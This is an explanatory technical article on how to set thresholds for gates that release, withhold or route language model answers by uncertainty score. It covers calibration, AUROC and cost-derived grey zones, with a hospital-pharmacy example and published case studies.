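# Heuristic and formally derived thresholds for gating language model outputs by uncertainty

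## What an uncertainty gate does and what its threshold decides

An uncertainty gate is a rule that decides what happens to a language model's output. It compares a score, which estimates how likely the output is to be wrong, with one or two thresholds, and then releases the output, withholds it or sends it for checking. Machine learning researchers were studying this idea before language models, as selective prediction, where a classifier may decline some of its inputs and makes fewer mistakes on the rest. Language models made it pressing because they write wrong answers as fluently as right ones. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out another reason, which is that more and more of their output goes straight to software that acts on it without a human reading it first.

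Suppose a hospital pharmacy runs a question-answering system for its staff, and someone asks for the molecular target of the cancer drug sotorasib. The correct answer is a mutant protein, KRAS G12C. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use this question as an example in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*: given identical instructions, a model sometimes answers G12C and sometimes G12D. The pharmacy's gate can show the answer, reply that it has no reliable answer, or pass the question to a pharmacist. Let p be the estimated probability that the answer is correct. A gate with thresholds at 0.3 and 0.7 releases the answer when p is at least 0.7, withholds it when p is below 0.3, and sends questions in the grey zone between them to the pharmacist. Some systems store the uncertainty, 1 − p, instead, which reverses the comparisons but leaves this grey zone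 at 0.3 to 0.7. A simpler gate has a single threshold and two outcomes.

### Where the score comes from

Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, observe that no quantity a model produces while generating text is the probability that the whole answer is correct. Every gate therefore uses a substitute for p. Many substitutes do not lie between 0 and 1, and Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, count this among the main limitations of the field.

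Token probability is the uncertainty score that takes the least computation. A language model builds text from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each one a probability given everything before it. The product of these is the probability that the model writes exactly this string, which doesn't directly measure how doubtful the answer is. With a probability of 0.95 for every token, a five-token answer gets 0.77 and a twenty-token answer gets 0.36, though the longer one need not be any more doubtful. Developers therefore often take the geometric average per token, which gives both answers 0.95. The result is no longer the probability of any particular event. Farquhar and colleagues use the same length normalisation and concede that it has "little theoretical justification".

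Token probabilities also mix doubt about the facts with doubt about the phrasing. "KRAS G12C" and "It targets the G12C mutant of KRAS" split the probability between them although they mean the same thing. Semantic entropy, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, removes the doubt about phrasing by grouping answers by meaning. The system samples several answers to one question (ten, in their main experiments) and puts two answers in the same group when each entails the other. Farquhar and colleagues used another language model to judge entailment. The system then adds up the probability in each group c to get P(c) and computes the entropy, or average surprise, as −Σ P(c) ln P(c). If the provider hides the token probabilities, the share of samples in each group can be used as an estimate of P(c). With that estimate, ten samples that split 7, 2 and 1 over three meanings have an entropy of 0.80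 nats, and ten that all share one meaning have an entropy of zero.

Semantic entropy is not a probability, even when rescaled to run from 0 to 1. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, divides the entropy by its largest possible value, the logarithm of the number of samples. On that scale the 7–2–1 split scores 0.35. An even split between two answers scores 0.30, so it counts as *less* uncertain, even though its leading answer has only half of the samples. A score of 0.30 therefore does not mean a 30% chance of error. Semantic entropy also misses consistent errors, with or without rescaling. It detects answers that vary arbitrarily from run to run, so a model that has learned a misconception and repeats it ten times scores zero.

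Simple agreement scores a candidate answer by the share of samples that match it, without computing entropy. This share estimates the probability that the model would give the same answer again under the same sampling settings. Kang and colleagues warn that a low temperature, which makes sampling less random, makes samples agree whether or not they are right. The score is also coarse, and *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that its precision depends on the number of samples. If the answer is itself one of five samples, the score can only be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, so thresholds of 0.65 and 0.8 have the same effect.

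A developer can also ask the model to state its confidence, such as "85%", after its answer. This number does refer to the right event, the answer being correct, but nothing guarantees that answers marked 85% are correct 85% of the time. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), small models answering from memory stated an average confidence of 91.4 out of 100. A cut-off of 50 therefore rarely filtered anything out, and moving it between 0 and 80 changed every metric by at most 0.3 percentage points. Models also tend to repeat the same few values. Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, tested nine models on three benchmarks and found between 1 and 13 distinct confidence levels for each pairing of model and benchmark. With so few levels, there may be no threshold that releases the most confident 70% of answers.

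A probe instead uses the model's hidden state, a long list of numbers the model holds while processing text. The probe is a small classifier trained on the hidden states behind answers already graded right or wrong. Alves and Vermeersch's probe has 2,305 parameters: a weight for each of the 2,304 numbers in the final hidden state, and a constant. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) read the hidden state after the question but before the first word of the answer. Their probes, trained on trivia, still predicted success on other knowledge datasets. Because a probe is trained to predict correctness, its output estimates the probability that an answer is correct, which is what a gate needs. That estimate can still be poor. Alves and Vermeersch found that their probe's estimates were too low, partly, they say, because their training procedure put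 less weight on correct answers.

### Ten scored answers

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the pharmacy system has answered ten questions, a pharmacist has graded the answers, and one of these methods has supplied a p for each. In each row, the middle columns give the two rates that result if a single threshold equals that row's p, so that the gate releases that answer and every answer above it.

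| Answer | p | Grade | Acceptance rate | Accepted-answer error rate | √p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.96 | correct | 10% | 0% | 0.98 |
| B | 0.91 | correct | 20% | 0% | 0.95 |
| C | 0.86 | wrong | 30% | 33% | 0.93 |
| D | 0.78 | correct | 40% | 25% | 0.88 |
| E | 0.72 | correct | 50% | 20% | 0.85 |
| F | 0.61 | wrong | 60% | 33% | 0.78 |
| G | 0.52 | correct | 70% | 29% | 0.72 |
| H | 0.38 | wrong | 80% | 38% | 0.62 |
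| I | 0.20 | correct | 90% | 33% | 0.45 |
| J | 0.06 | wrong | 100% | 40% | 0.24 |

The acceptance rate, called coverage in the literature, is the share of outputs that the gate releases. The accepted-answer error rate, or selective risk, is the share of released outputs that are wrong. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, write the acceptance rate as P(U ≤ t) and the accepted-answer error rate as P(E = 1 | U ≤ t), where U is the uncertainty score, t is the threshold and E = 1 means the answer is wrong. The condition U ≤ t matters because users of a gated system see only the released answers, whereas the overall error rate, 40% in the table, covers every answer the system writes.

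At a threshold of 0.7 on p, the gate releases A to E, and one of the five answers is wrong. At 0.5, it releases 70% of the answers with an error rate of 29%. At 0.9, it releases only A and B, which are both correct, and holds back four other correct answers. Raising the threshold can also increase the error rate. Going from 0.7 to 0.8 raises it from 20% to 33%, because the gate now holds back D and E, which are correct, but still releases C, which is wrong despite its high p. With a grey zone from 0.3 to 0.7, the pharmacist receives F, G and H, two of which are wrong, and the gate withholds I and J, one of which is correct.

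Alves and Vermeersch ran the same exercise on 10,705 graded answers from an open model with two billion parameters. Nearly all the answers were to questions about short passages of text. Releasing everything gave 81% accuracy. A threshold of 0.53 on their probe released 62% of the answers at 95% accuracy, and a 97% accuracy target reduced the share released to 38%. Of the answers held back at 0.53, 43% were wrong, so reviewers would find errors more than twice as often as in the full workload.

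A threshold of 0.53 can correspond to 95% accuracy for two reasons. First, the threshold is the lowest score that gets through, and a typical accepted answer scores higher. In the table, the five answers above 0.7 have an average p of 0.85. Second, the probe's scores were poorly calibrated, falling well below the actual frequencies of correct answers. Scores are calibrated if about 70% of the outputs scored 0.7 are correct, about 90% of those scored 0.9, and so on. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts answers into bins by score, takes the gap between average score and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. In the table, the top five answers average 0.85 and 80% of them are correct, while the bottom five average 0.35 and 40% are correct. The ECE is therefore about 0.05, though ten answers are far too few to establish anything.

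If p is calibrated, the expected error rate among released answers is the average of 1 − p over those answers, so a threshold of 0.7 keeps it at 30% or below. But a calibrated score may not separate correct answers from incorrect ones. If six of ten answers were correct, a score of 0.6 on all ten would be perfectly calibrated, but the gate could only release all of them or none. Alves and Vermeersch saw something close to this. Their model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.07, much better than the probe's 0.22, but no threshold on it yielded released answers that were even 90% accurate.

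### Why a good AUROC does not place the threshold

The stated confidence fell short on ranking quality, the tendency of correct answers to score above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer outscores a randomly chosen wrong one. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) writes it as a count over pairs, with half a point for ties. The table has six correct answers and four wrong ones, which make 24 pairs. Among the wrong answers, C outscores four correct answers, F outscores two and H outscores one, so 17 pairs are in the right order and AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71. Random scores give 0.5 on average and perfect separation gives 1. Alves and Vermeersch measured 0.88 for their probe and 0.57 for stated confidence. Farquhar and colleagues, using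 models that are now several generations old, averaged 0.79 for semantic entropy and 0.69 for entropy without the grouping.

The last column of the table replaces every p with its square root. The order of the answers stays the same, so AUROC is still 17/24. But the gate at 0.7 now releases seven answers instead of five, its error rate rises from 20% to 29%, and the grey zone shrinks to H and I. *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (Woo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that any strictly increasing rescaling leaves AUROC unchanged, and gives a starker example. Two models are each right 65% of the time, but one always reports 65% confidence and the other always reports 99%. A ranking measure gives both models the same score, but a gate at 0.7 would block every answer from the first and release every answer from the second, 35% of which would be wrong.

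Scores are also routinely rescaled. Alves and Vermeersch applied Platt scaling to their probe's scores, fitting an S-shaped curve from raw scores to observed correctness. The ECE fell from 0.22 to 0.006, while AUROC did not change. The threshold of 0.53 applies to the old scale, so keeping it after recalibration would change which outputs the gate accepts.

Even on a fixed scale, AUROC averages over every possible threshold, but an operator uses only one. Four of the scores that Alves and Vermeersch compared had the same AUROC, 0.80. At a target of 95% accuracy, the share of answers an operator could release ranged from 9.0% to 22.7% across these scores, because meeting a strict target depends almost entirely on how few wrong answers are ranked near the top. Kang and colleagues report that researchers generally prefer measures like AUROC because they don't require a threshold. That is reasonable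 for comparing methods, but it also means that a table of AUROC values can leave an operator with no way to choose a threshold.

### Four origins of a threshold

A fixed threshold comes from convention or intuition, without labelled data. The grey zone of 0.3 to 0.7 is often chosen this way. Choosing a threshold like this is risky because it may not fit the actual scores. The cut-off of 50, for example, lies below nearly all the stated confidences, which average 91.4, even though it looks like the middle of the scale.

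A tuned threshold is the one that performed best on a labelled sample. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure as picking a target and choosing a threshold that meets it on a set of graded answers. Alves and Vermeersch's threshold of 0.53 is tuned, and they state that it does not bound the error rate of future answers.

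A threshold can also be derived from the penalty for a mistake. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a scoring rule under which answering has a higher expected score than abstaining exactly when p exceeds a level set by that penalty. This threshold treats p as a true probability, so it is only as good as p's calibration. A certified threshold does not need p to be a probability. Dong and Shinnou's procedure accepts any score, including raw entropy. It uses labelled answers to bound the error rate among accepted answers with stated confidence, provided that future questions come from the same source as the labelled ones.

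Information theory also provides bounds that relate the entropy remaining in an answer to the lowest error rate any decision rule could reach. Such a bound limits what a gate can achieve, but it does not determine what the threshold should be.

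## Choosing a threshold by convention or tuning, and what 0.3 and 0.7 assume

Researchers have proposed many ways to score a language model's output but have written much less about how to choose a threshold, as Sarmah, Li and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric*. They advised developers to start with the harm a mistake could do and how much harm the organisation will tolerate. Several recent gates use thresholds chosen on other grounds.

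### Where published numbers come from

Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BLUE*, built a gate that controls whether a self-driving model describes its reasoning in words before it picks an action. The gate reads the model's hidden state at each video frame and produces a score from 0 to 1. If the score exceeds 0.66, the model writes out its reasoning. This gate doesn't release or withhold answers, but it also needs a threshold. Ling and colleagues say they chose 0.66 "without tuning". They reasoned that language can help on a route, make no difference or do harm, so they divided the range into three equal parts and put the threshold at the bottom of the top one.

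Ling and colleagues' data don't support dividing the score into equal thirds. Language helped on 14.5% of their test routes, made no clear difference on 61.8% and did harm on 23.6%. They also trained the gate on two classes, not three. A route counted as positive if language raised the success rate by more than 10 percentage points, and as negative otherwise. Neutral and harmful routes therefore had the same label, so a score in the middle third does not mean "neutral". Raising a threshold can never let more frames through, whatever the score, so the drop in how often the model writes at higher thresholds is not the sign of good calibration that they take it to be. A threshold of 0.66 still worked well. The system completed 76.2% of its routes successfully, compared with 66.9% when it wrote at nearly every frame and 69.6% when it never wrote.

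An unexplained threshold can also fail completely. In *Evidence-Grounded Ensemble Diagnosis of 802.11 Packet Captures*, Henry, Pradhan and Popovic (2026) describe a system at Cisco in which language models diagnose faults from recordings of Wi-Fi traffic. The system accepts a diagnosis automatically if its score reaches 0.70 and otherwise sends it to a person. They give no reason for choosing 0.70. The score is a weighted average of three things: whether the cited evidence exists and supports the diagnosis, how much repeated runs agree, and whether a second model agrees.

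The composite ranged from 0.075 to 0.625 over 103 cases and averaged 0.293. No case reached 0.70, so the gate would have sent every diagnosis to a person, even though about 96% of the final diagnoses were correct. Henry and colleagues report that the system can accept 96% of cases automatically, but that figure is without the confidence gate. A lower threshold might not have helped, because the composite's AUROC for the final diagnoses was 0.41, worse than random. That estimate is very uncertain, however, since there were only four errors to detect.

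Corrective RAG, a retrieval method from 2024, is an older example that uses two thresholds. It scores retrieved documents before a language model answers from them. It uses the documents if they score above the upper threshold, discards them and searches the web if they score below the lower one, and combines them with a web search if they score in between. Its developers set the two thresholds separately for each dataset, so there is no standard pair to reuse on a new one.

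### A tuned 0.70 that missed its target

A threshold of 0.70 can also come from data. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (Nandakishore, 2026) tests a gate on a version of Laya, a small open model that answers questions about business records, such as how severe a security incident is, by giving a probability to each possible answer. Nandakishore preregistered the gate's design and procedure before fitting anything. The procedure split 400 test cases, each with five questions, into two halves. On the first half, Nandakishore recalibrated the model's probabilities, then tried twelve thresholds and kept the lowest one at which no more than 10% of accepted answers were wrong. This was 0.70, at which 9.2% were wrong.

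On the second half, the same threshold released 67.2% of the answers, and 14.0% of those were wrong. The 95% confidence interval for this error rate, 11.4% to 16.9%, lies entirely above the 10% target. The gate was still useful, since releasing every answer would have given an error rate of 23.6%.

The second half was no harder than the first. When Nandakishore compared the halves at equal acceptance rates using the original scores, the error rate was 14.3% on the first and 12.7% on the second. The mistake was using the same 1,000 answers both to recalibrate the scores and to choose the threshold. The preregistered rule had selected isotonic regression, a flexible recalibration method that fits a rising curve with many steps. The curve fitted chance patterns in the sample and pushed many of its wrong answers below the threshold, so 0.70 looked safer than it was. Nandakishore later tried a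 method with a single adjustable number, which is far less prone to such overfitting. With it, a threshold of 0.75 gave error rates of 9.4% on the first half and 10.0% on the second, while releasing 59.8% of the answers.

Nandakishore also retrained the model and repeated the whole procedure, which this time gave a threshold of 0.75. The error rate was 8.7% on the data used to choose the threshold and 10.3% on the test data, so the test result narrowly missed the target in the same direction as before.

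The average combines kinds of record with different error rates. Of the answers the first gate released about security incidents, 14.7% were wrong, compared with 8.6% for invoices. One wrong answer about a security incident had a recalibrated probability of 1.0, so no threshold could have stopped it. "Wrong" means that the answer disagreed with labels from another language model. Since no human expert graded the answers, the true error rates could be higher or lower.

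### What the band from 0.3 to 0.7 assumes

A grey zone of 0.3 to 0.7 is the right choice only under particular conditions, although its round, symmetric bounds make it look neutral.

One condition is that the score is a calibrated probability. Before recalibration, Nandakishore's model was underconfident, with an average confidence of 55% and an accuracy of 77%. A threshold of 0.70 on these original scores released 18.8% of the answers, and 99.5% of those were correct. On the recalibrated scores, the same threshold released 67.2% of the answers, and 86.0% of those were correct. The model and the questions were the same, so an operator who adopted 0.70 by convention could have had either result, depending on whether the scores were recalibrated.

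Many scores run from 0 to 1 without being probabilities. Sarmah and colleagues compared three software libraries that rate how faithful an answer is to the documents supplied with the question, using the same 7,703 answers and the same language model as the rater. To let through 80% of the answers labelled faithful, the threshold had to be about 0.75 with UpTrain, 0.67 with RAGAS and 0.49 with DeepEval. To let through 97.5%, it had to be zero with all three, which amounts to having no gate. The threshold also depended on the statistical method, ranging from 0.35 to 0.75 for UpTrain across the methods they tried for the 80% target.

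Because the band is symmetric around 0.5, it also assumes that releasing a wrong answer is as bad as withholding a correct one. In the hospital pharmacy, if the correct target of sotorasib is withheld, someone spends a few minutes with a reference book, while showing the wrong target could mislead a decision about treatment. Alves and Vermeersch similarly recommend a stricter accuracy target for patient records than for support tickets, because an incorrect entry in a patient record is hard to reverse, while a mislabelled ticket is easy to correct.

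Even if the two mistakes are equally bad and the checker is never wrong, 0.3 to 0.7 is the best band only if a check is 30% as bad as a mistake. The band also doesn't set the checker's workload, because the number of outputs between 0.3 and 0.7 depends on how the scores are distributed. In the Wi-Fi system, 71% of the model's stated confidences were exactly 0.95. A gate on stated confidence would have released all of those outputs without a check, whereas a gate on the composite score would have released nothing.

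### Scores with too few values to cut

Finally, using the band assumes that the score takes enough different values for a cut at 0.3 or 0.7 to separate the answers. Alves and Vermeersch tested this on their 10,705 graded answers. The model's stated confidence took only 8 distinct values, and the same model's judgements of each answer in a separate call took 13. Both scores looked well calibrated. The table gives the share of answers that a gate could release while keeping them at a given accuracy.

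| Score | ECE | Released at 90% accuracy | Released at 95% accuracy | Released at 97% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the hidden state | 0.22 | 85.5% | 62.1% | 38.2% |
| Random forest trained on the text | 0.30 | 73.1% | 22.7% | 4.6% |
| Average token log-probability | 0.11 | 71.8% | 15.4% | 8.4% |
| Laya, without fine-tuning | 0.07 | 57.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Same model as judge | 0.07 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
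| Stated confidence | 0.07 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The three scores with the lowest calibration error release almost no answers at 95% accuracy. The judge's row is the same at every target because the judge gives only a few distinct scores, which leaves few possible thresholds. About 50 answers get its highest scores, and any threshold that releases more lowers accuracy below 90%.

Alves and Vermeersch explain this by splitting up the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between an answer's score and its outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). The Brier score equals a calibration error, minus the resolution, plus a constant that depends only on the overall accuracy. Suppose the N answers are grouped by score, with n_k answers and accuracy a_k in group k, and let a be the overall accuracy. Then the resolution is Σ (n_k/N)(a_k − a)². If every group is as accurate as the whole set,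 the resolution is zero and no threshold can help. The resolution was 0.012 for stated confidence, 0.029 for the judge and 0.064 for the probe.

A score that takes many values can also make a poor gate. Laya's scores spread over a continuous range and were well calibrated, but their resolution was only 0.029, the same as the judge's, and at 95% accuracy a gate could release just 0.2% of the answers.

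Because these thresholds are all tuned, Alves and Vermeersch chose each one on nine tenths of the data and tested it on the remaining tenth. The probe met all its targets, but a linear classifier trained on the text did not. With its threshold set for 97% accuracy, the classifier reached 94.2%, so its error rate was nearly twice the intended one. It released only 2.8% of the answers at that target, or about 300, so fewer than ten errors determined its threshold. A larger model might judge its answers better than this small one did.

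Sun and colleagues found the same coarseness in a range of larger models on yes-or-no classification tasks. Across their 25 model-benchmark pairs, the models used a median of six confidence levels, and a median of 58% of cases had the same stated confidence. GPT-4o mini used only two levels on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, so a gate could release either all its answers or only those at the higher level.

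Recalibration moves the existing score levels without creating new ones, so it doesn't solve this problem. Asking the model for three decimal places made the ranking worse in all six pairings that Sun and colleagues tried. Adding random noise to the scores created new values but left the share of cases a gate could release unchanged in 17 of 18 pairings.

Token probabilities are finer, but only two of the nine models made them available, and for those two between 65% and 94% of cases scored above 0.99. If a system rounds its scores or offers only a fixed set of thresholds, it can't distinguish most of these cases. Recalibration then helps a lot by spreading the scores out. For GPT-4o mini, it raised the share of cases that a gate could release at a 5% error rate from 0–5% to 63–75%. A system that stores exact scores gains nothing from recalibration, because the order of the cases stays the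 same.

The most effective remedy was to ask the model ten sub-questions about each case and train a classifier to combine the answers. When Sun and colleagues did this, the median number of levels rose from 6 to 228, and the largest group of tied cases shrank from 58% to 3%. But this remedy was also the most demanding, since it needs labelled data and ten calls per case. It improved the ranking in only 4 of the 25 pairings, while using ten paraphrases of the original question improved it in 9. The gains came mostly with weaker models, so an operator with a strong model would mainly get finer control over the acceptance rate.

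Agreement between samples is a coarse score when there are few samples. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026) scored 60 answers to arithmetic problems by the share of three further samples that matched, so the only possible scores were 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. With a grey zone of 0.3 to 0.7, a gate releases an answer if all three samples match it, withholds it if none do, and sends the rest for checking. Of the 60 answers, 58 scored 1. The reported AUROC of 0.75 implies that two of the four wrong answers were among those 58, so no threshold could have separated those two from the correct answers.

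Ties can also distort a reported accuracy. In another of Sethi's experiments, keeping the 30 highest-scoring of 50 answers appeared to give 100% accuracy. But the cut fell inside a group of eight tied answers, so the accuracy could have been anywhere from 96.7% to 100% depending on their order in the file. A gate with a fixed threshold has to release all eight or none.

### When a round number is good enough

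Sethi also used a fixed threshold that is easy to defend. The gate replaced an answer with a new one if fewer than half of the three samples matched it. Sethi chose 0.5 before the analysis because, with three samples, it means a majority. Any other number between 1/3 and 2/3 would have produced the same gate. The rule needs no labelled data, and an operator can explain it in a sentence. An easy explanation is less useful when it is wrong, as it was for the three equal parts in the driving system.

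Another defence is that the exact number sometimes matters little. In the driving system, Ling and colleagues found good results for every threshold they tried between 0.6 and 0.8. This is probably because language made no clear difference on most routes, so a wrong decision by the gate there wasted only computing time. But they learned that the threshold mattered little in this range by measuring outcomes in driving tests at different thresholds. For a second benchmark, built from recordings of real driving, they chose the threshold using held-out data.

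Gates with an error target are often much more sensitive. On Nandakishore's recalibrated scores, moving the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 lowered the error rate from 14.0% to 10.1% and the acceptance rate from 67.2% to 53.4%. With Alves and Vermeersch's probe, raising the accuracy target from 90% to 97% cut the share of released answers by more than half.

A fixed threshold is therefore reasonable when mistakes are easy to undo and nobody has promised a particular error rate. Even then, an operator should look at the scores first, which requires no labels. In the Wi-Fi system, a histogram of the composite scores would have shown that none reached 0.70. The distribution of scores can't determine the threshold by itself, though. Sarmah and colleagues tried a method that uses only the average and spread of the scores, and it gave no useful thresholds because the scores clustered near 0 and 1.

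If the operator has promised an error rate, a round number can still serve as a starting point while people grade the first outputs. Its advantage over a tuned threshold is that the graded answers played no part in choosing it, so the error rate measured on them is a fair estimate and needs no correction for trying many thresholds. If 14 of the first 100 released answers are wrong, the estimate is 14%. Nandakishore's 9.2% was not a fair estimate because it came from the same answers used to choose the threshold.

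## Deriving the grey zone from the costs of error, silence and checking

An operator can assign a cost to each kind of mistake and calculate where the gate should switch from one action to another, instead of picking a round number. The calculation takes a few lines of algebra. Any threshold already in use implies a judgement about these costs, so an auditor can reverse the calculation to work out that judgement and question it.

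### Chow's rule and penalties for wrong answers

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) studies recognition systems that can reject an input instead of classifying it. For example, a machine that reads printed characters might pass a smudged one to a clerk. Suppose a wrong output costs 1, a rejection costs d, and a correct output costs nothing. If an output has probability p of being correct, releasing it has an expected cost of 1 − p, so the system should release it when 1 − p is at most d, or equivalently when p is at least 1 − d. The threshold should therefore be 0.7 if a rejection costs 30% as much as an error, and 0.9 if it costs 10% as much.

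Chow also derived a relation between the error rate and the rejection rate, which applies here if p is calibrated. Raising the threshold just past the answers that score exactly 0.7 removes 30 errors for every 100 answers rejected. The same step at 0.9 removes only 10 errors per 100, so as the threshold rises, removing each further error means rejecting more correct answers. Adding up these steps gives the error rate at any threshold from the rejection rates alone, without labelled answers.

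*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule of the same kind for marking tests of language models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a mistake or "I don't know", so a model loses nothing by guessing. Under the proposed rule, each question states a threshold t, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, while "I don't know" still scores zero. An answer with probability p of being correct then has an expected score of p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when p is above t and zero when p = t, where answering and abstaining are equally good.

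With t = 0.7 the penalty is 2.33 points. An answer with p = 0.8 then has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 2.33 = 0.33, so it beats silence, while an answer with p = 0.6 has an expected score of −0.33. With t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, and the expected score of the answer with p = 0.8 falls to −1. The 2025 text misprints the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which would put the threshold at 0.67. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), by the same researchers, uses the correct value of 3.

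Under Chow's rule, a rejection has the same cost whatever the right answer was, whereas under the test scoring, silence loses a point only if the model would have been right. To express the scoring rule as costs, let L be the cost of releasing a wrong answer and M the cost of withholding a correct one. Releasing costs (1 − p)L on average and withholding costs pM, so the gate should release when p is at least L/(L + M). A threshold of 0.7 therefore means that a released error is 2.33 times as bad as a withheld correct answer. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5.

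### Adding a check

Now suppose the gate can also send an answer to a checker, at a cost of c, and that the checker is perfect, releasing every correct answer and blocking every wrong one. The expected costs are:

- release: (1 − p)L
- withhold: pM
- check: c

Checking beats withholding when c < pM, which means p > c/M. It beats releasing when c < (1 − p)L, which means p < 1 − c/L. The grey zone therefore runs from c/M to 1 − c/L. These bounds are 0.3 and 0.7 only if c/M and c/L both equal 0.3, which requires that L = M and that a check costs 30% as much as an error.

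The pharmacy's costs would be quite different. Suppose a check takes a pharmacist five minutes, a colleague spends twenty minutes with reference books when a correct answer is withheld, and a released error does as much harm as 250 minutes of lost work. Then L = 50c and M = 4c, and the grey zone runs from 0.25 to 0.98. Of the ten scored answers in the earlier example, this gate releases none, checks eight and withholds two. The eight checks add up to 8c, and one of the withheld answers was correct, which adds 4c, for a total of 12c. The conventional band of 0.3 to 0.7 needs only three checks, but it releases one wrong answer and withholds one correct answer, for a total of 57c.

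As checks become more expensive, the two thresholds move closer together, and they meet when c/M + c/L reaches 1. Beyond that point there is no grey zone, and the gate has a single threshold at L/(L + M). If L = M, the thresholds meet when a check costs half as much as an error. In the pharmacy, a check would have to cost 3.7 times as much as it does now for the grey zone to disappear.

The lower threshold depends on the assumption that the checker only approves or blocks the model's answer. A pharmacist who spots an error will often supply the right answer too, and then a check is worth having even if the model is almost certainly wrong. Suppose the check always ends with a correct answer, and silence costs S whether or not the model was right, because the person asking has to look up the answer either way. A check is then better than silence at every value of p, provided that c is less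 than S. The lower threshold disappears, which leaves Chow's rule, with one threshold at 1 − c/L.

### Checkers who make mistakes

Real checkers let some wrong answers through and block some correct ones. Let b be the share of wrong answers that the checker passes and a the share of correct answers that the checker blocks. The expected cost of a check rises to c + paM + (1 − p)bL, and comparing it with the other two actions gives these bounds:

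- lower threshold: (c + bL) / ((1 − a)M + bL)
- upper threshold: ((1 − b)L − c) / ((1 − b)L + aM)

With L = M = 1, c = 0.1 and a = b = 0.1, the grey zone is 0.2 to 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.9 for a perfect checker with the same c. The table gives other cases, including the pharmacy's costs in units of one check.

| L | M | c | a | b | Grey zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.30–0.70 |
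| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.10–0.90 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.20–0.80 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.30–0.70 |
| 50 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25–0.98 |
| 50 | 4 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.43–0.97 |
| 50 | 4 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.70–0.97 |

When the two mistakes are equally bad and a equals b, the checker's error rate adds to the cost of a check. The conventional band therefore also fits a checker whose checks cost little but who is wrong 20% of the time. In the pharmacy, the checker's mistakes matter much more at the bottom of the zone than at the top. If pharmacists pass 10% of wrong answers, the lower threshold rises from 0.25 to 0.70, because each error they miss costs as much as 50 checks. The system should then withhold an answer with p = 0.5 without sending it to a pharmacist. Operators can estimate a and b by having a second expert grade a sample of the answers the first one passed and blocked.

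Using a single a and a single b assumes that checkers are equally reliable on every answer. *Audit-of-Understanding* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar simplification. In its method, a language model lists the assumptions it needs to solve a maths problem, and an audit step decides which of them the problem supports. The paper gives the audit one rate for rejecting supported assumptions and another for accepting unsupported ones, each averaged over all problems. But questions that are hard for the model may also be hard for the checker. If so, b is higher inside the grey zone than overall, and an operator should measure it on the answers that the gate sends for checking.

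Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published these formulas in 1980 for deciding whether to treat a patient who may have a disease, and doctors have used them for decades. The doctor does nothing if the probability of disease, p, is below a "testing threshold", treats at once if p is above a "test-treatment threshold", and orders a test if p is in between. Treating corresponds to releasing an answer, and a and b are the test's false negative and false positive rates.

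The computer scientist Yiyu Yao later developed a general theory of "three-way decisions", in which a system accepts, rejects or defers. Yao's version has six costs, two for each action depending on whether the item is good or bad, so a check can cost more on one kind of answer than on the other. For instance, a pharmacist might confirm a correct answer in five minutes but need fifteen to be sure that an answer is wrong. With a perfect checker and the pharmacy's other costs unchanged, this difference raises the lower threshold from 0.25 to 0.5, while the upper one stays at 0.98.

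### When a check means gathering more evidence

Some systems respond to a doubtful answer by looking for more evidence, one piece at a time, until p leaves the grey zone. Abraham Wald worked out the theory of this in the 1940s. For each new piece of evidence x, his sequential probability ratio test divides the probability of seeing x if the answer is correct by the probability of seeing x if it is wrong. The system multiplies these ratios together as they arrive. It releases the answer once the product reaches an upper limit, withholds it once the product falls to a lower limit, and otherwise looks for more evidence.

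The limits on the product of the likelihood ratios depend on the error rates the operator will tolerate. If the system may release a share b of wrong answers and withhold a share a of correct ones, the upper limit is about (1 − a)/b and the lower limit about a/(1 − b). Multiplying the prior odds that the answer is correct by the product gives the updated odds. With even prior odds, p = 0.7 corresponds to a product of 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, which is the upper limit for a = b = 0.3. Stopping at 0.3 and 0.7 therefore means tolerating the release of about 30% of wrong answers and the withholding of about 30% of correct ones. To lower both rates to 5%, the product has to reach 19 or fall to 1/19, which puts the thresholds at 0.95 and 0.05.

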